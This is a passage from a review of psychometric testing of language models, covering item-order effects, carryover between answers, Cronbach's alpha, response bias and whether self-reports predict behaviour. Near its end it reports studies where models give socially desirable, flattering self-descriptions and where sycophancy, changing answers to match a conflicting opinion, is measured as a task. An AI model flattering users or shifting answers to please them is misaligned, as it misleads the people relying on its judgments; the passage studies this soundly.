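*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that one estimate of the effect of proximity was equivalent for Qwen 2.5 7B and for people when both orders were pooled. But Qwen's estimate differed by 0.367 between the two orders, while the human estimate differed by 0.036, which was indistinguishable from zero. The study did not directly test whether the models were more sensitive to order than people, but it does show that a pooled result can match the human one even when the result from each order alone does not reliably match it.

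At temperature 0, a model that takes a questionnaire 30 times in the same order may produce nearly the same score each time. The small spread makes the score look precise, but all the runs share whatever effect that order has, and more runs would not remove it. If a trait score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across orders, a researcher needs 36 different orders to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.05.

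Randomising the order of the items can also show whether their usual order causes an error in the average. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash answer a media survey as invented Koreans, with the whole questionnaire in one prompt. The fixed order began with questions about generative AI, went on to attitudes to new technology and ended with media use. The model underestimated how many people watch short videos. This error remained when the researchers randomised the order, so the fixed order was not its main cause.

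### Order effects without the model's own answers

In all these experiments, a change of order rearranges both the items and the model's own earlier answers. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) avoids this with a test in which the model reads someone else's answers and estimates that person's trait. Each record contained three statements about the trait, answered either all high or all low, and three fillers answered at the midpoint. The researchers then changed the order of the six statements.

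When the models judged a person from six statements, every model's estimates depended somewhat on the order of the statements. Order sensitivity was 0.043 for GPT-6 Sol, 0.066 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.114 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The models had no answers of their own to stay consistent with, so consistency pressure can't explain the effect. The order in which a model reads the evidence seems to matter by itself. But describing oneself in 120 statements is a different task, and these figures don't predict how far a self-reported score would move.

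### When a model is nearly certain of every answer

The repetition model assumes that answers are probabilities like 0.9 and 0.5. Kang tested whether this holds for a real language model, Qwen3-4B, using 18 pairs of two-answer survey questions. For each pair, Kang read the model's probability for each answer to the first question, then put each answer into the conversation in turn and read the probabilities for the second question. Kang then repeated this with the questions in the opposite order.

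For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. Asking it to respond as a survey participant barely helped, since the same was true of 7 of the 8 pairs tested that way.

The order could still reverse an answer. In one pair, the probability of a yes to one question was 99 percentage points higher when that question came second. In other pairs, the order made no visible difference. Clinton's and Gore's ratings moved by a few points, but this model's answers mostly stayed the same or flipped.

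When a model is certain of its answers, it is very hard to work out what kind of carryover is present. In the repetition model, the order effect is the repetition rate multiplied by the difference between the two items' probabilities. The effect is therefore zero if a model is certain to agree with both items, whatever the repetition rate, and should equal the repetition rate if the model is certain to agree with one and reject the other. But if the model is also certain of its second answer, it will appear to repeat either always or never, so a single pair of items cannot show a repetition rate of 30%.

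The size of the order effect also depended on which letter stood for which answer. Kang ran 13 of the pairs both with A for yes and B for no and with the letters swapped. In one pair, changing the question order shifted the two questions' yes probabilities by a total of 136 percentage points with one assignment and 19 with the other. An order effect measured with only one assignment may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the questions.

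Kang's experiment covers one small model and no personality items, and a five-point scale allows smaller changes than a choice between two answers. PERSIST offers some related evidence from personality items. It measures uncertainty by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to its answer, so complete certainty gives a perplexity of 1. In most of the models where Tosato and colleagues could measure it, reasoning lowered perplexity, even though the answers varied more between runs. A model can be very confident in a rating and still give a different one, with equal confidence, when the items are reordered.

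### Order and the pattern of answers

Trait scores discard most of the information in a completed questionnaire, including how the answers relate to one another. In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, Yuan (2026) studied how GPT-4o answered the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as American and Chinese-American personas. For each completed questionnaire, Yuan built a correlation matrix, a table of how strongly different parts of the answers go together, and compared these matrices with the ordinary Big Five scores.

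According to Yuan's abstract, randomising the item order reduced performance by 21% for trait scores. For correlation patterns, performance fell by 42% when the questionnaires being compared had different orders. When they shared an order, correlation patterns recovered to 84%, compared with 76% for trait scores. The abstract does not define what these percentages measure, so they can't be converted into points on a personality scale, but they suggest that correlation patterns depend more on item order than trait scores do.

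Yuan concludes that the pattern arises under a particular order and is not intrinsic to the persona. The pattern still carries information, since it recovers under a shared order, perhaps because a persona's answers and the sequence of items combine in a repeatable way. In studies that compare models or personas by how their answers correlate, giving each one its own random order may make two personas appear to have different structures when they would look alike if they answered the items in the same order.

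## Are the cleaner profiles from shared context real?

Yuan's correlation patterns depended on the order of the items, so any statistic based on correlations between answers may depend on it too. The best-known such statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which researchers usually cite as evidence that the items of a scale belong together. Alpha is sometimes higher for answers from a shared context than for answers from separate contexts. This may be because the model describes itself more accurately when the rest of the questionnaire is in its context, or only because its answers influence one another.

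### Three meanings of consistency

The word "consistency" covers three different properties in this literature. The first is run-to-run agreement, which is high when a model gives the same answers each time it takes the questionnaire. Sequential administration usually improved this agreement in CAPE. The second is internal consistency, which is high when respondents who score high on one item of a scale tend to score high on the others. The third is compatibility among the answers in a single questionnaire, which requires opposite statements to get opposite ratings, so that a model that calls itself talkative doesn't also call itself quiet.

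Repeatable answers aren't necessarily consistent with each other. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and gemma-3-1b-it, chose the same number for all 300 items of a Big Five inventory. A model like this could repeat its answers perfectly in every run, but unless the number is 3, the midpoint of the scale, it contradicts itself on every pair of opposite items. Researchers couldn't calculate its internal consistency from repeated runs, because answers that never vary can't correlate.

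Some questionnaires for people check whether answers are compatible with each other. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long clinical questionnaire, has a Variable Response Inconsistency scale that counts contradictory answers to pairs of related items. *MindShift* (2025) applied the MMPI to language models. Internal consistency was high among models that scored below 80 on this scale, the usual cut-off for people, while models above 80 gave untrustworthy results. Researchers need a check like this as well as alpha to tell whether a profile makes sense.

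### What goes into Cronbach's alpha

For a scale with k items whose average correlation with one another is r, alpha is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Researchers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items before they calculate r, the average correlation between items. With ten items and an r of 0.10, alpha is 1/1.9, or 0.53. If r rises to 0.30, alpha is 3/3.7, or 0.81. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, class an alpha between 0.5 and 0.6 as poor and one between 0.8 and 0.9 as good, so this change would move the scale from poor to good. Alpha would rise by the same amount even if carryover alone had caused the extra correlation.

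Alpha also depends on the number of items. A 60-item scale with an average correlation of only 0.05 between items has an alpha of 0.76. When alpha is already high, a small increase in it can reflect a large increase in the average correlation. For a 12-item scale, alpha rises from 0.85 to 0.94 when the average correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.57.

Alpha also doesn't measure how much respondents differ. If half of a simulated group answers 3 to all ten items and the other half answers 4, alpha is 1, even though no two people's trait scores differ by more than a point. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), on simulated attitudes to retirement, treats high correlations combined with unusually small item variances as a sign of stereotyped profiles, in which answers to the items rise and fall together but vary less than real people's do. Comparing the item variances with those of a human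 sample would reveal the problem.

### Who are the respondents?

In research on language models, the respondents may be repeated runs of one prompt, different personas given to one model, or different models, and alpha means something different in each case.

With repeated runs, separate contexts should give an alpha of about zero, however stable the model is. Suppose a model answers each of ten forward-keyed items with 4 half the time and 5 half the time. In separate contexts, its answers are independent, so the items don't correlate across runs. The trait score is still steady, with an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.16 between runs.

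If the model instead answers the same items in one conversation, and carryover raises the average correlation between items to 0.30, alpha rises from about zero to 0.81. The standard deviation of the trait score also nearly doubles, to 0.30, because a run that begins with high answers tends to continue with them. The profile looks more coherent but is less repeatable. So when the respondents are runs of one prompt, a high alpha is evidence of carryover, unless something else changed between runs, such as an update to the model.

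When a model is given personas, its answers differ because the descriptions differ. A high alpha then means that the model draws consistent conclusions from each description across the items of a scale. For example, given a shy editor who rarely leaves home, the model rates "is talkative" low and "tends to be quiet" high. This is useful to know for simulating people, but it is a fact about how the model plays characters and could be true of a model with no character of its own.

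When the respondents are different models, a high alpha means that the models differ in something that affects all the items of the scale, which could be extraversion or a habit of picking high numbers.

### How one planted answer can produce a high alpha

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave the 60 items of the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, both in separate contexts and in sequence. In the first tests, which used no personas, the two GPT models answered most items the same way every time, even with the temperature raised to 1, so there was too little variation to analyse.

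For each questionnaire, they then planted one of the five options as the model's reply to the first item and asked the other 59 items in the same context. They collected 100 questionnaires per model this way. There was still no persona, so the questionnaires differed only in the planted answer and any randomness in the output.

For Llama 2, alpha averaged 0.96 across the five traits, well above the 0.87 that the researchers give for people. It was 0.67 for GPT-3.5 and 0.65 for GPT-4. One invented answer had created enough shared variation to make Llama 2's answers to a personality test appear highly reliable. The planted answer concerned only one trait, but for the average to be this high, it must also have affected Llama 2's answers about the others. That is hard to reconcile with an ordinary personality, in which being outgoing has little to do with being tidy.

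Sühr and colleagues directly compared the two ways of giving the items, using 100 personas from a dialogue dataset. The correlations below come from solving the alpha formula for r, with the BFI-2's 12 items per trait. They are approximate because the published alphas are averages over the five traits.

| Model | Alpha, separate contexts | Alpha, sequential | Implied correlation, separate | Implied correlation, sequential |
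|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Alpha was higher for all three models when the items were given in sequence, but the difference was small for the GPT models. Most of GPT-4's internal consistency was already present when the prompt contained only the persona and a single item. Llama 2's alpha rose much more, which fits its strong reaction to the planted answer.

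All three models are from 2023. Sühr and colleagues don't say whether they flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items before calculating alpha. This matters for the planted answers because half of the BFI-2's items are reverse-keyed. If they flipped the answers, Llama 2 must have given largely compatible answers to opposite items. If they didn't, it could have reached an alpha of 0.96 by repeating much the same number. Carryover produced the result either way, but the two kinds would leave very different profiles.

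### Using reverse-keyed items to find the cause

Suppose a share t of the variation in each answer comes from the trait, a share b comes from a tendency to choose high or low numbers, and the rest is noise. Two items with the same key then correlate at t + b, because the trait and the tendency both push the answers in the same direction. If the items have opposite keys, reverse-scoring one of them means that the trait pushes both scores in the same direction but the tendency pushes them in opposite directions, so the correlation is t − b.

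A ten-item scale has 45 pairs of items. If all ten are forward-keyed, every pair has the same key. If five are forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed, 20 pairs have the same key and 25 have opposite keys. The table starts from separate contexts with t = 0.10 and b = 0, then adds 0.20 to either t or b.

| | Correlation, same key | Correlation, opposite keys | Alpha, all forward-keyed | Alpha, balanced |
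|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Shared context, model copies earlier ratings | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Shared context, model answers in character | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Copying lowers alpha on the balanced scale, while answering in character raises it. The forward-keyed scale doesn't distinguish the two. So if a shared context improves alpha only on scales with few reverse-keyed items, copying is the likely reason. The balanced scale works as a test only if the researcher flips the answers to reverse-keyed items before computing alpha. In the copying example, skipping that step would give an alpha of 0.70 instead of 0.46.

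A gain on a balanced scale is better evidence of a coherent character, but the model may have picked up that character from its own early answers. The character may also be a flattering one. A model that rates "is considerate" at 5 and "is sometimes rude" at 1 gives compatible answers that are also both flattering, so this calculation counts social desirability bias as part of the trait. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about their own method.

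The shift towards approved answers in larger batches could therefore raise alpha even on a balanced scale, but only if it is larger for some personas than for others. If every persona moved up by the same 0.8 points, the correlations, and so alpha, would not change.

### High reliability without any shared items

Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models, presenting each item in its own context. The figures here are from their 2023 preprint. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025.

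The variation among simulated respondents comes from combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five wordings of the response scale, which gives 1,250 respondents per model. One biography describes someone who gardens, takes photographs, travels and bakes pies. Another describes someone with depression and anxiety who works at home and seldom goes out. Every simulated respondent answered 419 items, so each model produced 523,750 answers. These are the alphas for the five scales of the IPIP-NEO, which has 60 items per trait.

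| Model | Lowest alpha | Highest alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 70B, without instruction tuning | −0.63 | 0.07 |

A model can produce a clean result without seeing the other items. GPT-4o reached an alpha of 0.97 when it saw one item at a time. A habit of choosing high or low numbers can't explain that score, because the IPIP-NEO has nearly equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. Instruction tuning affected reliability far more than model size did. Llama 2 70B was unreliable without instruction tuning, but its reliability was mostly excellent with it.

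*‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a news article from St John's College, Cambridge about the journal version, explains that earlier researchers gave models entire questionnaires at once, which skewed the results because each answer built on the one before. Giving each item in a separate context prevents this. But Serapio-García and colleagues used only separate contexts, so their results can't show how large the skew would have been.

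The prompts did share the biography. When GPT-4o rated 60 statements about neuroticism for the anxious editor, it read about the anxiety 60 times. Its answers correlate because they share a source, much as a person's answers do, but here the source is a few sentences the researchers supplied. The high alphas are good evidence that GPT-4o can apply a description consistently, but we can't tell from them whether it has a stable personality without a biography.

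The 1,250 respondents also come from only 50 biographies, each used 25 times with small changes of wording. Serapio-García and colleagues concede that this variation is not random enough for a conventional factor analysis, which looks for the smallest set of underlying dimensions that can account for the correlations among items. They still ran an exploratory one. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the items grouped under the same dimension as they do in people. For Llama 2-Chat 7B and the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x7B, fewer than 45% did.

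Traits that should be distinct also overlapped. GPT-4o's scores for the same trait on two different inventories had an excellent average correlation of 0.90, but its scores for different traits still correlated at 0.42 on average. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average correlation between different traits was 0.55. A biography that makes the model give a high rating for agreeableness seems to affect its ratings for the other traits too. None of the overlap can come from carryover between items.

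### The same inventory with 56 models as respondents

Meyer and colleagues also used the same 300-item inventory in separate contexts but reached a much bleaker conclusion. They used no personas and treated each of the 56 models as one respondent.

Their test compares each respondent's average answer to forward-keyed items (F) with their average answer to reverse-keyed items (R), before any reverse-scoring. In their equation, each answer is the scale midpoint, plus the respondent's distance from it on the trait (minus for reverse-keyed items), plus the respondent's bias, plus noise. Ignoring noise, a respondent with trait level θ and bias b on a five-point scale has F = θ + b and R = 6 − θ + b. The correlation ρ between F and R is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because F and R rise together.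 The share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models. The bias share is therefore 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, it was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every item lowers the models' range only slightly, to about 78–87%.

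These percentages describe the differences between models, not how much of any one model's answers comes from bias. If all 56 models had the same very agreeable character and differed only slightly in how readily they chose high numbers, bias would account for 100% of the variation between them, even though each model's answers would mainly reflect its agreeableness. The actual results don't fit this example, because the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale while their biases were spread out on both sides of zero. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, isn't an obvious explanation.

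The two studies had different respondents, which explains why the same inventory in separate contexts gave near-perfect reliability in one and mostly bias in the other. Serapio-García and colleagues measured how one model's answers change from biography to biography. If GPT-4o rated every statement half a point too high under every biography, the bias would not change the correlations between items, and alpha would still be 0.97. The bias shows up only when researchers compare that model with others, or compare its answers on opposite items.

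Sühr and colleagues found this kind of bias in models with respectable alphas. On a 50-item inventory, they subtracted the average flipped answer to reverse-keyed items from the average answer to forward-keyed items. The result, which is twice the bias in the equation above, was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people, yet its alpha with personas in separate contexts was 0.90.

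### Reverse-keyed items and apparent reliability

Meyer and colleagues then looked at 29 scales and tasks, five from the Big Five inventory and 24 on attitudes to risk, in which anywhere from none to half of the items were reverse-keyed. Across these instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average inter-item correlation at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

On scales with almost no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.61, with alphas from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales, the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha was sometimes negative, down to −0.52 on one task. A large b would produce this drop. On a balanced scale with k items, the average correlation is t − b/(k − 1), so on a long scale the bias almost cancels out and the average is close to t. An average near zero therefore means that the models hardly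 differed on the trait.

The pattern held in all ten prompting conditions, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. Some conditions put each item in a fresh context, and others left the earlier items visible. The researchers also reversed the order of the options and read the models' probabilities instead of having them write an answer. In one set-up, the history contained real people's recorded answers instead of the model's own. The result was nearly the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

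The bias appears even when the model sees only one item, so carryover can't be its original cause. It also remained when the earlier items stayed visible. But the ten correlations describe the pattern across instruments and don't measure the size of the bias in each condition, so they don't show whether a shared context makes a given model's bias larger or smaller.

The evidence is also weaker for personality than the main correlation suggests. All five Big Five scales are close to balanced, with 40–60% of their items reverse-keyed, so the high alphas among unbalanced measures come entirely from questionnaires and tasks about risk. The models were more biased on these risk measures than on the personality scales. Meyer and colleagues think this may be because training data contain more about personality tests.

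The study also provides little evidence about how the strongest commercial models behave in a shared context, because the researchers ran all ten proprietary models only in fresh contexts. These models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was roughly double it for openness and extraversion. Still, the profiles of two of them, Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, differed noticeably depending on whether the researchers scored only the forward-keyed or only the reverse-keyed items.

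### Do the five traits appear?

A clean Big Five profile also needs five distinguishable traits. Sühr and colleagues tested this with a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a structure specified in advance fits the answers. One measure of fit, the comparative fit index, should be at least 0.95. For a model with all five traits, they got these values:

| Respondent | Separate contexts | Sequential |
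|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Sharing the context improved the fit for all three models, but it remained far too low. The fit for people was also below 0.95 on this simple structure, at 0.71 on a different Big Five inventory. But when the researchers tested each trait separately and allowed it three narrower components, the fit for people rose to 0.90, while GPT-4 stayed at 0.50 in separate contexts and 0.55 in sequence. Because the structure fits so badly, Sühr and colleagues argue against interpreting the models' alphas as reliability.

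The traits were also strongly correlated in a much larger and more recent sample. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave an inventory to 244 models from 49 families. They had first assessed five candidate inventories and found that the original items did not describe language models adequately, but adapted items could. Even so, four of the Big Five traits collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores.

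That 3% is compatible with the 81–90% from Meyer and colleagues. Zierahn and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in scores lies between models, while Meyer and colleagues measured how much of the variation between models is bias. If both results held for the same inventory, models would differ little, and most of that difference would be bias.

Zierahn and colleagues do not say in their abstract whether the models saw the items separately or together, so the collapse can't count as evidence for or against either mode. Carryover could contribute to it if the items shared a context. They also compared models before and after alignment training and found that the training moved scores towards socially desirable traits, which suggests another cause. If some models have had more of this training than others, scores on all the socially desirable traits would rise and fall together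 across models.

Correlations between answers can also come from the models themselves. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* compared 50 models on 45 questionnaires and found that one dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in their scores. This dimension partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about subjective states and bodily experience. A model that denies having feelings might reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". In Meyer and colleagues' equation, this would count as response bias, even though the model would be reacting to what the statements say.

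### What separate contexts remove

When each item is given in a separate context, earlier answers can't influence later ones, so any remaining correlation between items must come from the model's weights or from what the prompts share, such as a persona or the wording of the scale. This makes a high alpha easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the score measures personality, because response bias, a tendency to give socially desirable answers, and the poor fit between human items and language models can all affect even a single answer.

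To find out what a shared context adds, a researcher could give a balanced inventory to the same model with the same personas, once with each item in a separate context and once with all items in sequence, and report the correlations for same-key and opposite-key pairs separately. Half the sum of the two correlations is the trait share t, and half their difference is the bias share b. Suppose the correlations were 0.40 for same-key pairs and 0.30 for opposite-key pairs in separate contexts, and 0.60 and 0.30 in sequence. Then t would rise from 0.35 to 0.45 and b from 0.05 to 0.15, so half of the apparent gain among same-key items would be copying.

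The rise in t would need two more checks. If the correlations between different traits also rose, the model would probably be giving more flattering answers overall for some personas than for others. If the traits stayed distinct, the researcher could repeat the sequential runs with the items in several different orders. A persona's extraversion score would stay the same across orders if it came from the description, but would vary with the first few answers if it came from carryover.

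## Which way of asking comes closer to a known profile or to behaviour?

Checks on carryover can show that a profile depends on the procedure, but they can't show which profile is correct, because no one knows a model's true extraversion. Some tasks do have an outside standard. Researchers can compare a model's answers for a fictional character with people's ratings of that character, its answers on behalf of a real person with that person's own answers, and its description of itself with what it does afterward.

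### Evidence about a person and the other items

A model that answers for someone else needs evidence about that person in its context, such as a character description or some Facebook posts, whether the researcher presents each item in a separate context or the whole inventory at once. This choice only affects whether the model can see the other target items, meaning the items it has to answer.

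The way a model is shown someone's earlier survey answers is easy to confuse with the way it is asked new questions. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) tests "digital twins", models set up to answer as particular people. The model receives a person's earlier answers, either as a transcript or rewritten as a profile, and predicts their answers to new questions. The form of the earlier answers varies, but the model always answers all the new questions in a single call. The results can therefore show which form works better, but not whether the model would do better with one question at a time.

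When a model answers all the items in a shared context, its earlier guesses about the person appear alongside the real evidence. If it wrongly rates a Facebook user as talkative, it may rate the same user as sociable partly for that reason. But seeing the other items could also help it notice relevant details in the posts. Only a comparison with the person's real answers can show which effect is larger.

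### Fictional characters with human ratings

In CAPE, separate-context and sequential administration gave models repeatable but different profiles. To judge between the two procedures, Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 characters from works such as *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory*, and gave each character the 44-item Big Five Inventory. They compared the average profile from three runs with human annotators' ratings, leaving out traits on which the ratings were too ambiguous.

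| Respondent | Alignment with human ratings (higher is better) | Mean error (lower is better) | Identical answers across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 67.44 | 8.21 | 4.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, separate contexts | 67.92 | 6.94 | 34.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, sequential | 68.69 | 6.45 | 51.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, separate contexts | 68.62 | 6.67 | 34.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, sequential | 68.93 | 6.42 | 48.1% |

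The alignment score is hard to interpret because the best system beats random answers by only 1.49 points. Like CAPE's comparison of trait profiles between runs, it ignores a shift that affects all five traits equally, so a model could make a character much too agreeable, neurotic and extraverted without losing any points.

The mean error separates the models from random answers more clearly. Sequential administration reduced this error by 7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 4% for GPT-4-Turbo. Sandhan and colleagues do not give the error's unit, but the values are too large to be points on a five-point scale.

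They also do not report a significance test for these gains. With 32 characters, the standard error of the average gain is the standard deviation of the individual gains divided by √32 (about 5.7). For the average gain to be at least twice its standard error, that standard deviation would have to be below about 1.4 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which gained 0.49, and below about 0.7 for GPT-4-Turbo, which gained 0.25. Since the average errors are between 6 and 7, the gains could easily vary more than that from character to character. Both models improved, but they played the same characters, so the second result is not an independent replication.

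Sequential administration made the answers much more repeatable but only slightly more accurate. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the repeatability, because random variation adds to the error even when a model represents the character equally well. Averaging three runs removes only part of this variation. If averaging 30 runs in each mode eliminated the gap, the gap was probably due to noise.

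The test is weak evidence that a shared context helps these two older models play a character. It can't show which of GPT-4-Turbo's own profiles describes the model better, because the model has a description to follow only when it plays a character.

### Facebook users with their own scores

Di Cursi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of whole-inventory and separate-context administration. They asked GPT-4, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer the 60-item BFI-2 as each of 125 Facebook users, and compared the resulting trait scores with the users' own. In both modes, the models answered with and without the user's posts, which averaged 867 words, so the design separates the effect of reading the posts from the effect of seeing the items together. The researchers ran each condition five times at temperature 0 and got nearly identical results each time.

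The table gives the average distance, in points on the five-point scale, between predicted and actual trait scores. It includes the cases where the researchers report an error both with and without posts.

| Mode | Model and trait | Without posts | With posts | Same typical score for every user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-inventory | Llama, agreeableness | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Whole-inventory | Mistral, extraversion | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
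| Whole-inventory | Gemma, neuroticism | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Separate-context | GPT-4, openness | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Separate-context | GPT-4, agreeableness | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Separate-context | Gemma, openness | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The last column estimates the error from ignoring the posts and giving every user the group's typical score. We calculated it from the spread of the users' scores. In a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the centre is about 0.8 standard deviations. Openness scores have a standard deviation of 0.62, so the error is about 0.49.

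None of the six predictions made with posts beats this constant guess. The guess is hard to beat because it uses the group's typical score, which a model doesn't know in advance. The researchers mainly compare the models with a random draw from a large sample of internet users, which is much easier to beat. The random draw had an error of 0.68 for openness, 0.75 for agreeableness and 0.97 for neuroticism.

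Di Cursi and colleagues report that the benefit of the posts was clearer in the whole-inventory mode, but this doesn't mean that the mode was more accurate. In that mode, Llama gained 0.65 points for agreeableness, largely because its error without posts was well above that of a random draw. GPT-4 gained only 0.09 points in separate contexts but ended with a smaller error. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't favour separate contexts either. The complete results varied by trait, model and mode, and the researchers do not name one mode as more accurate overall.

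Average errors can also hide poor predictions for unusual people. When items were given in separate contexts, GPT-4's error for openness was about 1.1 points for the quarter of users with the lowest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the top quarter. The median user scored 4.25, so a model that rates nearly everyone as open will look accurate on average.

GPT-4 did best across the range on agreeableness in the whole-inventory mode, where the posts helped most with the least agreeable users. In the experiments on social desirability bias, longer lists of items made GPT-4's answers about itself more agreeable, but here a full list of 60 items didn't stop it from using evidence that someone was disagreeable. Llama and Mistral also seemed to make some use of the posts for conscientiousness, though not equally well for high and low scorers.

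The two prompts differ in more than the number of items. With one item per prompt, the model must treat the posts as the truth about itself and answer in the first person. With the whole inventory, it isn't given that rule and must return a structured list of 60 answers. If one mode had clearly done better, these differences could have been part of the reason.

The researchers also gave the models a user's actual Big Five scores instead of the posts, and GPT-4 reproduced extraversion and neuroticism well even for users with very high or low scores. They ran this test only with the whole inventory because, they argued, it lets a model express the profile across all the items together. They did not test whether GPT-4 needs to see the items together to do this.

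### Predicting other questionnaires from 20 answers

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models 816 people's answers to 20 Big Five items and asked the models to predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience.

Their main measure compares the correlations between scales in the predicted answers with those in the human answers. They plot one set against the other and fit a line, whose slope k is 1 when the correlations are equally strong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, k was 1.42, so two scales that correlate at 0.30 among people would correlate at about 0.43 in the model's answers. All the language models they tested exaggerated the human correlations.

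Asking many questions in one prompt could have caused the exaggeration, because a model that sees its earlier answers might make the later ones fit them too neatly. Liu and colleagues checked this by having Gemini predict each target item separately. The slope was still 1.42. Shuffling the 20 Big Five items gave a slope of 1.41, but this changed only the order of the evidence, not the order of the target items.

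The single-question result is good evidence that Gemini exaggerates the links between traits even when the other target items aren't in the prompt. It doesn't show that the two modes were equally accurate for individuals, or even that they gave the same answers, because correlations don't change if every score is too high by the same amount. The check also covered only one model.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, found the same exaggeration using only separate calls. They gave models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students on one questionnaire and asked for the students' answers on six others, one item per call. Among 14 small open models, the slope tended to rise with size. It was 0.52 for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and 1.53 for the version with 14 billion.

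The studies disagree about the cause. Liu and colleagues argue that models' answers lack the random errors that weaken correlations in people's answers. Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations for such errors and still found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Either way, separate contexts don't guarantee that the links between traits will match their strength in people.

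### What models say and what they do

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared what 11 models said about themselves with what they did in four tasks:

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many cards to turn over in a game where some cards carry penalties.
- **Sycophancy:** it answers moral dilemmas, sees a conflicting opinion and answers again.
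- **Honesty:** it answers factual questions, rates its confidence and later rates it again.
- **Implicit bias:** it sorts words in a test designed to reveal stereotyped associations.

The models completed either the 44-item Big Five Inventory or a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards that action. For each task, the second questionnaire asked about one of two policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game.

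The questionnaire and the task were in one conversation in the same-session condition, while the task started a new conversation in the separate-session condition. The experiment therefore varied whether the model could see the completed questionnaire during the task. It did not vary whether the model could see the Big Five items together, because they always came in a single block.

The researchers ran each model many times, varying the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and calculated how well its questionnaire scores predicted its behaviour from run to run. These are the average correlations for the planned-behaviour questionnaire.

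| Task | Questionnaire score | Same session | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Questionnaire answers predicted sycophancy only while the questionnaire was in the context. For honesty, most of the correlation remained in separate sessions, but much of it came from a few models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97 in separate sessions, while seven other models had 0.15 or less. In the implicit bias task, stronger intentions to be unbiased correlated with more stereotyped associations, whether or not the questionnaire was in the context.

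The averages also hide large differences between models. Across all the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation fell only from 0.75 to 0.65 in separate sessions, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. No other model had a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

### How a shared session creates agreement

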